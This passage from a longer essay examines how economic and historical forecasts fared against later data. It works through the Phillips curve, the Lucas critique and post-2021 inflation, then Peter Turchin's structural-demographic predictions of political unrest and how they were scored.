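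To fit the curve, he sorted the 53 years into six bands of unemployment and averaged each band, which left six points. He estimated two of the curve's numbers by least squares from the four points below 5 per cent unemployment, and set the remaining one by trial and error so that the curve passed close to the other two points. The result, with both quantities in per cent, was

> wage growth + 0.900 = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394)

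For 2.5 per cent unemployment, raising 2.5 to the equation's exponent gives 0.279. Multiplying by 9.638 gives 2.69, and subtracting 0.9 leaves wage growth of 1.8 per cent a year. The same steps give wage growth of almost exactly zero at 5.5 per cent unemployment. Phillips concluded that prices would stay stable with unemployment a little under 2.5 per cent if productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, and that wages would stop rising at about 5.5 per cent unemployment.

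Averaging hides a lot of variation in the data. In the cycle of 1879 to 1886, the relation hardly appeared until Phillips recalculated those years with a different wage index. He had reason to suspect the original index, but he would have had less reason to look for another if the original had shown the relation.

### How far the later years were a test

Most years from 1913 to 1948 do not lie near the curve. In 1921, when unemployment was 17 per cent, the formula gives a wage cut of 0.7 per cent, but wages fell by 22.2 per cent. Phillips attributed this to the sudden jump in unemployment and to falling import prices. But the exception he had stated at the start of his paper covered only rapid rises in import prices, so he extended it to fit this case.

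The formula did better in the calmer years from 1925 to 1929. Unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages changed by −0.60 per cent a year, close to the −0.56 that the formula gives. Phillips remarked that anyone could have predicted this from the pre-war data. It was not a very demanding test, because the curve is so flat there that any unemployment rate between 9.7 and 12.5 per cent gives a figure between −0.5 and −0.6. But the formula correctly predicted that mass unemployment would barely move wages, which was useful to know because the government had been trying to force prices down.

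The table has the figures for 1948 to 1957.

| Year | Actual wage growth (%) | Wage growth on the 1861–1913 curve (%) | How Phillips explained the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.9 | 3.5 | Import prices, partly offset by wage restraint |
| 1949 | 1.9 | 4.1 | Government policy of wage restraint |
| 1950 | 4.6 | 4.4 | |
| 1951 | 10.5 | 5.2 | Import prices |
| 1952 | 6.4 | 4.5 | Import prices |
| 1953 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
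| 1954 | 4.4 | 4.5 | |
| 1955 | 6.9 | 6.8 | |
| 1956 | 7.9 | 8.0 | |
| 1957 | 5.4 | 5.2 | |

In the six years he left unexplained, the curve misses by about 0.1 points on average. Over all ten years it misses by about 1 point, while guessing the decade's average every year would have missed by 1.9 points.

Phillips got this agreement by adding a time lag. When he first plotted the years 1953 to 1957, they formed a loop around the curve in the opposite direction to the loops before 1913. The loop disappeared when he compared each year's wage growth with unemployment seven months earlier. He had already suggested that collective bargaining and arbitration might have delayed wage changes in the years just before 1913. But he chose the seven-month lag by looking at the same data it then fitted.

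This was partly a held-out test. Phillips estimated the curve's three parameters entirely from pre-1914 data and did not change them afterwards. Unemployment stayed between about 1 and 2 per cent after 1948, and a lag of a few months could not have hidden wage growth far from the curve's prediction. But the closeness of the fit owes a lot to the lag and to the years he treated as exceptions. Import prices rose by 26.5 per cent in 1950 and 23.3 per cent in 1951, well past the threshold in his example, so those exceptions followed a rule he had stated. His hypothesis did not mention wage restraint, so the exception he made for it followed no such rule.

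Phillips called his conclusions tentative. Sleeman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, argues from circumstantial evidence that Phillips was unhappy with the paper and that the economist James Meade persuaded him to publish it. Earlier, Sleeman (1983), in *Essays on the United Kingdom Phillips Curve*, had re-estimated a closely related set of equations on data for 1851 to 1979. He concluded that an economist in 1980 would have found them intriguing but been highly sceptical that they showed a stable curve.

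### An American menu

Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for the same relation in the United States. Their scatter of points looked discouraging at first. They set aside the years 1933 to 1941, when wages rose despite massive unemployment, and the early years of the First World War. The remaining years showed a fairly consistent pattern, though it shifted over time. Early in the century, wages stopped rising when unemployment was 4 or 5 per cent. After 1946, unemployment seemed to have to reach about 8 per cent before wages stopped rising.

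They then converted wage growth into inflation by allowing for productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, and called the result a "menu of choice". Stable prices would require about 5.5 per cent unemployment, while reducing unemployment to 3 per cent would mean inflation of about 4.5 per cent a year.

Samuelson and Solow didn't present the Phillips curve as a permanent menu of choices between inflation and unemployment, though they are usually said to have. Forder (2010) argues this in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, and their text supports him. They limited the menu to "the next few years" and warned that policy might shift it. They also suggested that a spell of low demand could lower people's expectations of wages and move the whole curve down, but they didn't pursue the idea. Humphrey (1986) writes that people widely took the curve for a lasting menu,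 and that its fit for 1948 to 1957 had suggested it was stable. The diagram, with its two labelled points, is also easier to remember than the caveats that follow it.

### A forecast against the data

In 1967 and 1968 Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman each predicted that the Phillips curve would shift. They argued from theory, against the recent data. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, plotted the American figures up to 1968 and highlighted the years from 1960 on, when inflation rose as unemployment fell.

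Their objection was that workers care about what their wages will buy. If everybody expects prices to rise by 5 per cent, a 5 per cent pay rise is no rise at all. In the version of Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, the curve moves up one-for-one with expected inflation:

> inflation = f(unemployment) + expected inflation

At one level of unemployment, f is zero and people get the inflation they expect. Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, called this level the natural rate of unemployment. He thought the rate could change, and that minimum wages and strong unions raised it.

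Suppose, using the menu's figures, that the natural rate of unemployment is 5.5 per cent and the government holds unemployment at 3 per cent, which adds 4.5 points to whatever inflation people expect. If people expect no inflation in the first year and the previous year's rate after that, inflation is 4.5 per cent in the first year, 9 in the second, 13.5 in the third and 18 in the fourth. Keeping unemployment below the natural rate therefore requires inflation to keep rising, because once people expect a steady rate, however high, unemployment returns to the natural rate.

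Both men also had to explain why the old data looked so stable. Phelps suggested that the published curves were averages of several different curves, from periods in which expected inflation had varied only a little. Friedman wrote that a curve should look well defined wherever average inflation has been steady, and that it should be higher where that steady rate is higher. His example of an unsteady case was Brazil, where unemployment at first rose sharply when the government cut inflation from more than 75 per cent a year to about 45, because wages were still rising at a pace based on the old expectations.

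These were dated, published forecasts that the best-fitting relation available would fail in a particular direction. They were also imprecise, because Friedman estimated that the initial benefit of unexpected inflation would last "two to five years", called this a personal judgment, and gave no figure for the natural rate.

### What the 1970s showed

The table compares the 1960 menu with actual US unemployment and consumer prices, using annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The menu's figures come from a straight line between its two labelled points. Samuelson and Solow drew a bowed curve, which would give slightly lower figures between those points.

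| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation on the 1960 menu (%) | Actual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | about 0 | 11.0 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | below 0 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | below 0 | 13.5 |

Samuelson and Solow's menu of inflation and unemployment rates was a good forecast for most of the 1960s, better than they had claimed. Then it failed completely. King (2008), using a broader price index, also finds inflation above 10 per cent in 1974–75 and again in 1981.

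Phillips's own formula fared worse. In 1975 about 4 per cent of British workers were unemployed, and at that rate the formula gives wage growth of 0.5 per cent. Average earnings rose by more than 25 per cent, which on the 1861–1913 curve corresponds to an unemployment rate below 0.5 per cent.

How much credit Phelps and Friedman deserve depends on how much of the rise in inflation and unemployment came from changed expectations and how much from the price of oil, which roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. A jump in the oil price can raise both even if expectations don't change. The most useful row of the table is therefore 1970, three years before the oil shock. Unemployment had risen by more than a point since 1968, yet inflation had also risen. Unemployment had been under 4 per cent for the four years before 1970, which fits Friedman's rough timing.

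Friedman and Phelps forecast the right direction, but the mechanism they proposed may have been wrong. Gordon (2018), in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve*, rejects their assumption that unemployment moves only when workers or firms misjudge prices, and prefers to start from how slowly firms and unions reset prices and wages. Sleeman (1983) tested a related assumption, that people gradually adjust their expectations to past inflation, and the British data did not support it.

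### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, generalised the lesson. His target was the use that economists made of large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Such a model has the form

> next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for a set of fixed numbers, such as the steepness of a Phillips curve, that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they put each into F, leave θ alone and see which result they prefer. Lucas argued as follows.

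1. The equations in F describe what people decide to buy, produce, charge and invest.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect to happen.
3. What they expect depends on how the government has been behaving.
4. So when the government changes its policy, and people come to understand the change, their decisions change and θ changes with them.
5. A simulation that keeps the old θ therefore describes a world that the new policy abolishes.

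He worked this out for the Phillips curve with a model of sellers who see the price of their own good at once but learn the general price level late. A baker whose bread fetches 5 per cent more can't tell whether people want more bread, in which case baking more would pay, or whether all prices are rising, in which case nothing has really changed. The sensible response is to go partway, depending on how often price rises have turned out to be local. Averaged over all sellers, this gives

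> output − trend = wβ × (inflation − expected inflation), with w = L/(L + G)

Here L is the variance of local prices around the general price level, G is the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is local.

If wβ is 1 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for decades, output is 2 points above trend in years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent. An economist who plots the data will find a reliable trade-off. If the government then makes 4 per cent inflation permanent, sellers come to expect it, the bracket becomes zero and output returns to trend. The earlier data could not have shown this, because expected inflation never moved and the constant in the equation had absorbed it. The slope can also change. If L and G are equal, w is one half, and if erratic policy then triples G, w falls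 to a quarter and the trade-off becomes half as steep.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well from one quarter to the next. Forecasters kept them accurate by repeatedly adjusting the constants to fit recent errors, which works when the models' parameters drift slowly. But that success is no evidence about what a new policy would do. He noted that statistical Phillips curves had roughly forecast the early phase of the inflation then under way but had missed the shift in the curves that the inflation caused.

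The point applies well beyond economics. When someone fits a model to one period, the fitted parameters reflect both a mechanism and whatever conditions stayed constant during that period. Data from that period cannot separate the two, because that would require the conditions to vary. Held-out years from the same period therefore cannot reveal the problem, and a curve that does not overfit at all can still fail in another period.

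Phillips's test is hard to square with Friedman's account, though. British prices were no higher in 1913 than in 1861, so people may well have expected stable prices. Between 1948 and 1957 retail prices rose by nearly 5 per cent a year, which should have raised expectations and begun to push the curve upwards, yet wages still returned to the old curve. Perhaps people who remembered falling prices between the wars took a long time to believe in permanent inflation, or perhaps the close fit was partly luck.

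### Whether a model of mechanisms transfers better

Lucas proposed modeling how people make decisions and estimating how θ itself depends on policy. This should work for rules that people know and understand. He thought no model could do it for improvised or secret policies, and he concluded that governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

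Friedman and Phelps are the best evidence that attention to mechanism helps. They had no better data than anyone else, but they identified the condition that was about to change. Their equations have since had trouble. In *Inflation Dynamics and the Great Recession*, Ball and Mazumder (2011) used Phillips curves that allow for expectations, estimated on American data for 1960 to 2007, to predict inflation from 2008 to 2010. Because unemployment had soared, the curves predicted a large fall in inflation, but it fell much less. They repaired the curve by using a measure of inflation that ignores extreme price changes and by letting the slope vary. Both changes had a basis in economic theory, but Ball and Mazumder made them after seeing the miss, so the repaired fit is an accommodation.

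The standard mechanism itself is also doubtful. Lucas's sellers have rational expectations, meaning that on average they forecast as well as the available information allows. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018) review evidence that the expectations of households and managers differ considerably from that assumption. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports a logical objection, that Lucas's remedy fails by the standard of his own critique. If people in the model foresee policy rationally, they should also foresee that governments sometimes change the rules, and an economist who treats a new rule as a surprise has left that out.

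*The History of the Phillips Curve* (2011), a survey by Gordon, describes two lines of research that developed after 1975, when the curve had broken down, and argues that each explains inflation in different environments. Mechanisms in general seem to be limited in this way. They apply more widely than curves fitted without a mechanism, because they make explicit some of the conditions on which the curve depends. But each also contains fitted numbers that depend on conditions the theorist has not thought of.

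### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

By the 2010s, American inflation hardly seemed to respond to unemployment. Gagnon and Collins (2019), in *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve*, showed that two explanations fitted the record equally well. The curve might have gone flat about twenty years earlier, or it might always have had a flat part at low inflation, where the economy then was. The two explanations implied different inflation rates if unemployment stayed low, so the coming years would test them.

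The pandemic disrupted the pattern. American unemployment averaged 3.7 per cent in 2019 and 3.6 per cent in 2022, while inflation rose from 1.8 to 8.0 per cent. Inflation then fell to about 3 per cent in 2024, with unemployment at only 4.0 per cent. No single curve relating inflation to unemployment alone can fit those figures.

Recent studies disagree about whether a bend in the Phillips curve explains post-pandemic inflation. *Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2026) uses data to the end of 2025 and finds that the American slope roughly doubles once unemployment is more than 1.2 points below its normal level, with a smoother bend in the euro area. The steeper slope accounts for part of the surge in inflation. In *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025) compared American cities as well as national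 figures and called the evidence for a bend "very fragile". They suspect that studies that find a bend have not properly controlled for expected inflation. If so, economists are again mistaking a shift in expectations for the shape of the curve, as Phelps thought they had in the 1960s.

Other researchers have split the relation into the effect of output on firms' costs and the effect of those costs on prices. In a post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the curve looks flat when economists measure the strength of the economy by output, and steep when they measure it by firms' cost of producing one more unit. Between 1999 and 2019, higher output barely raised that cost, but firms did pass cost increases on to prices. A rise in energy prices can therefore produce a lot of inflation with no change in unemployment. Lenzu (2026) adds in a companion post,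 *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?*, that small cost increases feed into prices roughly in proportion and large ones more than proportionally. One of the charts covers Belgian manufacturing from 1999 to 2023.

The euro area is a clear case. According to *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), energy prices and broken supply chains drove much of its inflation in 2021–22, whereas in the United States demand and a tight labour market mattered more. Firms also changed their prices more often. That is a problem for the standard modern model, in which each firm has a fixed chance of resetting its price in any quarter. If s is the share of firms that leave their prices alone, the textbook slope of the curve, measured against costs, is

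> (1 − s)(1 − 0.99s)/s

When 25 per cent of firms reset their prices each quarter, s is 0.75 and the slope is 0.086. When 40 per cent do, s is 0.6 and the slope is 0.27, about three times as steep. The value of s changed when costs jumped, although economists had treated it as a stable feature of how firms work.

Gagnon and Collins at least described their bend in the Phillips curve before the inflation surge. But they tied it to unemployment, which was almost the same in 2022 as in 2019. Economists who still favour a bend now often measure the labour market by job vacancies per unemployed person, which was far higher in 2022. That may well be the better measure, but they turned to it after seeing the inflation.

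## Peter Turchin's forecast of political unrest around 2020

Friedman and Phelps forecast the failure of a pattern that economists could check every year. Peter Turchin's best-known forecast was about political unrest, which is much harder to measure. In February 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that unrest was about to grow in the United States and western Europe, where it had been declining for decades. He based the forecast on a theory that scholars had built to explain why early modern monarchies collapsed.

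In the summer of 2020, after a Minneapolis policeman killed George Floyd, riots broke out across the United States and dozens of cities imposed curfews. Turchin said that as a scientist he felt "vindicated", as Chan (2020) reported in *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem*. It is not clear how much credit his theory deserves, because the original forecast was vague and Turchin later did most of the evaluating himself.

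### A theory of collapsing monarchies

Structural-demographic theory began with the sociologist Jack Goldstone. His 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* covered the English Civil War, the French Revolution, the fall of the Ming dynasty in China and a seventeenth-century crisis in the Ottoman Empire. Goldstone traced all four to population growth. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) describes how population growth leads to such crises in a farming society.

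When the population grows faster than farm output, food prices rise and real wages fall. Poor people move to the towns, where crowds form more easily, and an unusually large share of them are young. But cheap labour benefits landowners and employers, so more families grow rich and expect positions to match their wealth. The number of positions hardly grows, so the candidates form rival networks and fight over them. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Meanwhile the state has to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy at higher prices. It tries to raise taxes, rich and poor both resist, and eventually it goes bankrupt and loses control of its soldiers. The wars that follow kill enough people and ruin enough nobles for the process to start again.

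Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov found cycles of this kind, lasting two to three centuries, in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Elite overproduction was the most reliable sign of a coming collapse in their cases, more so than the poverty of ordinary people.

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Scholars can measure the pressure as it slowly builds, but nobody can say which event will release it. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, gives the example of the Tunisian fruit seller who started the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. The theory forecasts only the pressure. That limit is sensible, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because when a country under high pressure stays calm, a defender can always say that the trigger hasn't come yet.

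### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone proposed an index of this pressure, the Political Stress Indicator, and Turchin's 2013 paper revised its formulas. The index multiplies three numbers, one each for the population, the elites and the state:

> Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The population's number is Mass Mobilization Potential:

> MMP = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share of people aged 20 to 29)

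Here w, the relative wage, is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. It falls whenever wages grow more slowly than the economy.

For the elites there is Elite Mobilization Potential:

> EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s)

In this formula, e is the number of elites divided by the population, s is the number of government jobs divided by the population, and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person. EMP rises when elite incomes fall relative to GDP per person, and when more members of the elite compete for each government job.

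The state's number is State Fiscal Distress:

> SFD = (national debt/GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government)

The American version does not count elites directly. As Turchin and Korotayev (2020) explain in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, it works out their numbers and incomes from wages. Elites, on this model, share whatever the economy produces beyond what workers earn. If λ is the share of the population that works, then

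> ε = (1 − λw)/e

and elite numbers change at the rate

> de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

When the relative wage is below the level w₀, more people enter the elite than leave it, and the constant μ₀ sets how fast. Elite numbers therefore keep growing as long as the relative wage stays below w₀, even after it has stopped falling.

The following table uses invented figures, with λ at one half and s constant, so that it drops out of the comparison.

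| | Earlier | Later | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage, w | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Share living in cities | 0.75 | 0.80 | |
| Share aged 20–29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | |
| **MMP** | 0.141 | 0.200 | 1.42 |
| Elites per person, e | 0.02 | 0.03 | |
| Relative elite income, ε | 30 | 23.3 | |
| **EMP** (leaving out s) | 0.00067 | 0.00129 | 1.93 |
| Debt/GDP | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Share who distrust the government | 0.50 | 0.70 | |
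| **SFD** | 0.20 | 0.42 | 2.10 |
| **Ψ** | | | 5.76 |

The indicator rises nearly sixfold, although none of its three components much more than doubles and their average rise is only 1.8-fold. If elites had stayed at 2 per cent of the population, the indicator would have risen 2.6-fold. Elite numbers matter this much because they enter EMP both directly and through ε. Combining the two formulas gives EMP = e²/(s(1 − λw)), so a 50 per cent increase in elite numbers more than doubles EMP by itself.

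Multiplication fits the idea that a revolution needs angry crowds, divided elites and a weak state all at once, but Turchin assumes it rather than deriving it. The indicator also has no natural scale, so it can show that pressure is rising but not the value at which a country is in danger. Because both elite terms are calculated from the wage series, the American version has no separate measurement of elite overproduction, which is supposed to be the main cause of collapse.

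### From farming states to a modern democracy

Turchin acknowledges in his 2012 paper that several links in Goldstone's chain no longer hold in an industrial country. For example, population growth in the United States does not cause food shortages. He replaced the limit set by land with a more general rule that wages fall when the supply of labour outgrows demand. But demand now depends on technology and investment, and supply depends partly on immigration, so population growth alone is a weak predictor of wages. The wage model in his 2013 paper adds a term he calls culture for non-market forces such as social norms and the balance of political power. Each change is reasonable but also makes the theory easier to fit to the American record.

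The meaning of a weak state changed too. A seventeenth-century king who ran out of money could not pay his troops, but the United States kept meeting its payments as its national debt rose from roughly 63 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 95 per cent in 2011, after the financial crisis. That rise in debt alone multiplies the pressure in the indicator by one and a half. The distrust figure comes from a Pew Research Center poll that began in 1958, the year Turchin and Korotayev's American curve starts.

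The most awkward change is in the outcome being forecast, which in Ming China was the end of a dynasty. Nobody expected the United States to fall in 2020, so the forecast became one of rising unrest, and democracies have some unrest even in good times. Turchin had seen this difficulty, and for his 2012 paper he counted only events in which somebody died, partly because peaceful demonstrations and strikes are a normal part of democratic life and so, in his view, not political instability. He also allowed that elections can replace one set of elites with another without violence, if those in power are willing to leave.

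Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) found Turchin's theory of farming states plausible but saw many reasons to doubt that it applied to modern America. Scholars had checked the theory under one set of conditions and Turchin was now using it under another, which is the same problem Lucas found in economic models.

### Two reasons for one date

*Nature* had asked scientists for their forecasts for the new decade, and Turchin sent a short letter. He wrote that the United States and western Europe would probably see "growing instability" over the next ten years. He had two quite different arguments for this.

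One basis for Turchin's forecast was a roughly 50-year cycle in American political violence. His 2012 paper describes a database of 1,590 deadly riots, lynchings, assassinations and similar events between 1780 and 2010, which peak around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin argues that people who have lived through a violent period keep the peace while they are in charge, and that violence returns once they retire and a generation without those memories takes over. Adding 50 years to 1970 gives 2020. He called this "a simple projection, rather than a scientific prediction".

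Three peaks give only two intervals, which is a thin basis for a forecast. The pattern should also have produced a peak around 1820, but that was one of the calmest periods in American history. Turchin later attributed the missing peak to favourable conditions at the time, an explanation fitted after the fact. Chinese records show no such rhythm. The American data also contain a longer wave of about 150 years, which would put the next peak around 2040, according to a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog.

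Turchin also used the indicator to support his forecast. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin, 2020), he says that he had a working model by early 2010 and that its results for the United States scared him. The letter had no room for the model, so he published the details in 2013. The curve in Turchin and Korotayev's paper uses data up to 2011 and projects to 2020. This resembles the forecast of the 1980 election that Lichtman and Keilis-Borok published in 1981. Turchin may well have had the model's results in 2010, but readers that year could see only his conclusion.

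The rhythm implies that violence should fade after a few years, as it did in the 1970s, while the indicator implies that unrest should continue until wages recover and fewer people compete for elite positions. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast came from the indicator, and that the rhythm could only make matters worse. But the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* told early readers that Turchin had described a predictable 50-year cycle.

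Turchin did not say in the letter how much unrest would have to grow, how to measure it, or what would prove him wrong. He also later changed the dates. The letter was about the decade from 2010, but *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* (Turchin, 2016), written in November 2016, put the peak in the following decade. Two months later he described the 2010 forecast as one about the 2020s. The forecast as originally worded has to be judged by what happened between 2010 and 2020.

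### Scoring the decade

Turchin and Korotayev judged the forecast by that decade, and they finished the first version of their assessment in January 2020, before the pandemic and the riots. They used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which the political scientist Arthur Banks began in 1968. From its counts of eight categories of domestic conflict, they chose two: riots, meaning violent clashes of more than 100 people, and anti-government demonstrations, meaning peaceful gatherings of at least 100.

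In the United States, anti-government demonstrations and riots spiked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010, and then rose about tenfold by 2018. Britain followed the same pattern, though its earlier peak came in the early 1980s, and France, Italy and Spain also saw increases after 2010. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev left Germany out of their 2020 assessment because reunification complicates its figures.

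Turchin and Korotayev say less about the other six categories. They explain that government crises, purges and revolutions are too rare in mature Western democracies to show a trend, and they give no results for assassinations, general strikes or guerrilla warfare. During the riots of 2020, Turchin (2020) wrote that "almost all" of the indicators he and Korotayev had examined rose after 2010, without naming the exceptions. A theory of state breakdown is mainly about rare events, so a decade with hardly any of them is also evidence about the theory, even though leaving them out is normal statistical practice.

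Counting demonstrations is harder to defend. Turchin's 2012 definition of political instability excludes them, yet they outnumbered American riots five to one after 2010 and so make up most of the rise. The pattern continued in 2020, when more than 93 per cent of the demonstrations linked to Black Lives Matter involved no violence or destruction, according to the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED, 2020).

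Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive against the database of deadly events and found that riots in the two followed the same broad trends from 1920 to 2010. The check ends just where the tenfold rise begins, so it cannot show whether some of that rise came from the compilers finding more events than before. This is a real possibility because local news moved online during that decade.

### Unrest in countries without a model

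Someone who extended the trend in 2010 would have forecast continued calm. Turchin did better than that, and better than the optimists of the time. Turchin and Korotayev single out the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in 2011 that violence was in long-term decline. But Turchin's success was small, because American unrest was so low by 2010 that it had little room to fall, and a random guess about the direction of a single change would be right half the time.

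Turchin and Korotayev also count Britain as a success. However, the British model comes from *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017), and Korotayev was one of its four authors. The paper was published seven years into the 2010s, so for that decade the model is mostly an accommodation of events already known rather than a prediction.

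No model had been built for France, Italy or Spain, but Turchin and Korotayev find it interesting that unrest rose there too, in a remarkably similar way. This similarity may weaken their case. If each country's wages, elites and debts were producing its unrest, it should have risen at different times in the five countries, as it had in earlier decades. Simultaneous rises suggest a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, the austerity that followed it, or smartphones, which make protests easier to organise. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that their indicator leaves out influences from abroad.

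A country with a low indicator would make a better test. Stachowiak and Pasek, who had no part in the original forecast, applied its formulas to Poland in *Political Stress Index of Poland* (2024). They found no appreciable current pressure, whether they simulated the elite terms or measured them directly. The simulated version also closely matched the fall of communism, though they already knew that date. Yet in the autumn of 2020 Poland had its largest demonstrations since 1989, over abortion. If peaceful protest counts as instability, as it did in Turchin and Korotayev's paper, the model seems to have failed for Poland. If only deadly violence counts, Poland fits the model, but most of the rise in American instability disappears.

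### Thresholds for the 2020s

In January 2017, Turchin responded to requests for numbers with *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*. He used the database of deadly events, which averages 35 events every five years. He expected the 2020s to be worse than 1970 and perhaps as bad as 1920, with more than 100 events and more than 5 deaths per million people over five years. If violence had not passed these thresholds by 2025, he wrote, "then SDT [structural-demographic theory] is wrong".

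Turchin cautioned that politicians might listen and carry out reforms, that modern medicine saves people who would once have died of gunshot wounds, and that a single massacre can distort the death count. This forecast was still far better than the one in the letter, because it had a measure, a deadline and a stated result that would count as failure.

Early in 2026, Turchin declared his 2017 prediction correct. In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, he reports that the latest five years had "just exceeded 100 events" but does not mention the threshold for deaths (Turchin, 2026).

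Anyone can check this in the *US Political Violence Database*, which lists every event and is part of Seshat, a large online databank of historical information. Seshat describes the list as a work in progress. The entries for 2015 to 2019 and for 2020 to 2024 are as follows.

| | 2015–19 | 2020–24 | 2017 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 57 | 101 | More than 100 |
| Events with three or more deaths | 51 | 54 | |
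| Events with one or two deaths | 6 | 47 | |
| Deaths | 428 | 348 | |
| Deaths per million people | 1.3 | 1.0 | More than 5 |
| Events with ACLED as the source | 0 | 65 | |

Deaths fell, and reached about a fifth of the threshold. By the rule that Turchin set in 2017, the theory failed.

The number of events exceeds its threshold of 100 by one, but the list seems to count two shootings twice, under consecutive dates. One was in Springfield, Missouri, in March 2020 and the other in Jacksonville, Florida, in August 2023. Without the duplicates, the total is 99. New entries could easily push it back over 100, so the exact figure matters less than the reason for the increase. Large events barely increased, and almost all the growth is in events that killed one or two people. Of those 47 entries, 43 come from ACLED, which began covering the United States in 2020. The list looks thin for earlier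 years, with 11 such small events in 2014 but only 6 in the next five years combined. Much of the apparent surge is probably due to the change in data sources.

In 2012 Turchin compared two collections of American riots, one of 538 events and the other of 307, and found only 115 events in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations, and the same formula gives 538 × 307/115, or about 1,436 riots in all, of which the two collections together included roughly half. He concluded that nobody should use the database to compare distant eras. However, he set his 2017 thresholds by the peaks of 1920 and 1970, which requires such a comparison.

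A reader of the 2017 post estimated that shooting rampages alone were already producing about 70 events every five years, based on a separate list of mass shootings and the usual ratio of its count to the count in Turchin's database. A forecaster with no theory of elites could have predicted close to 100 events just by assuming that mass shootings would keep increasing.

Of the 101 entries, 84 fall under terrorism, a category that includes most mass shootings, and 8 are riots. In 2012 Turchin proposed a test. If the shootings were an early sign of a general crisis, he wrote, other kinds of violence should eventually join them, as they had at every earlier peak. Otherwise the shootings would die out. Neither has happened, and he now treats the dominance of lone attackers as a new finding that needs explaining. Clionadh Raleigh, who founded ACLED, doubts that most of these killings belong together.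 She told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that school shootings, racist assaults and the murders of officials are not "even coherently political".

Some figures support Turchin's forecast. Attacks on prominent people have clearly become more common. A Bloomberg analysis published by Carrier Management (2025) counted five assassinations or attempted assassinations of politicians since the start of 2021, the most for any such period since records began in the 1960s. Two were attempts on Donald Trump. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* finds seven assassinations in Turchin's database for 2020–24, more than at the 1960s peak and half as many as at the late-1860s peak. Kleinfeld (2026), in *Political Violence Overview 2026*, cites a 34.5 per cent rise in terrorism and targeted violence in the first eight months of 2025, compared with the same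 months of 2024. Turchin writes in his newsletter that the country is in a revolution, but he gives no threshold for what counts as one.

In France, commentators have begun using the theory to explain events after they happen. Turchin's *Work on Political Instability* lists several articles from October 2026 that attribute rioting in Paris to elite overproduction and a weakened state, along with a Le Monde report on sociologists' objections.

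### Ibn Khaldun and the House of Saud

Turchin's first dated forecast had better rules than the letter to *Nature*. *Scientific prediction in historical sociology: Ibn Khaldun meets Al Saud* (Turchin, Grinin and colleagues, 2006) begins with a retrodiction about the Roman Empire's conversion to Christianity.

The spread of Christianity in the Roman Empire is a good test case because a simple theory predicts definite numbers. If people mostly convert through Christians they already know, the number of converts each year should be proportional to the number of Christians, until few pagans remain. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent a decade. That gives about 6 million by 300, perhaps a tenth of the empire, and 34 million by 350. Because the empire is already known to have become Christian, only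 the pace of conversion can test the theory. Historians can check the pace by tracking the share of people with Christian names in Egyptian papyri. If conversion had depended mainly on the emperor Constantine, who adopted the religion in 312, growth should have been slow before then and sudden afterwards.

Turchin's forecast was about Saudi Arabia. The fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun thought that desert peoples conquer rich states because they are united, then lose that unity within a few generations of easy living. Turchin had already turned a version of this idea into a model of farming states with nomadic rulers, and he now adapted it to a kingdom that depends on oil. The model implied that government debt would become unmanageable in 5 to 20 years (between 2011 and 2026) and that the state would collapse soon afterwards. He contrasted this "Ibn Khaldun scenario"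 with an "IMF scenario", named after the International Monetary Fund, in which the kingdom avoids a crisis by reforming its economy and liberalising its politics. Events over the next two decades would show which scenario was closer.

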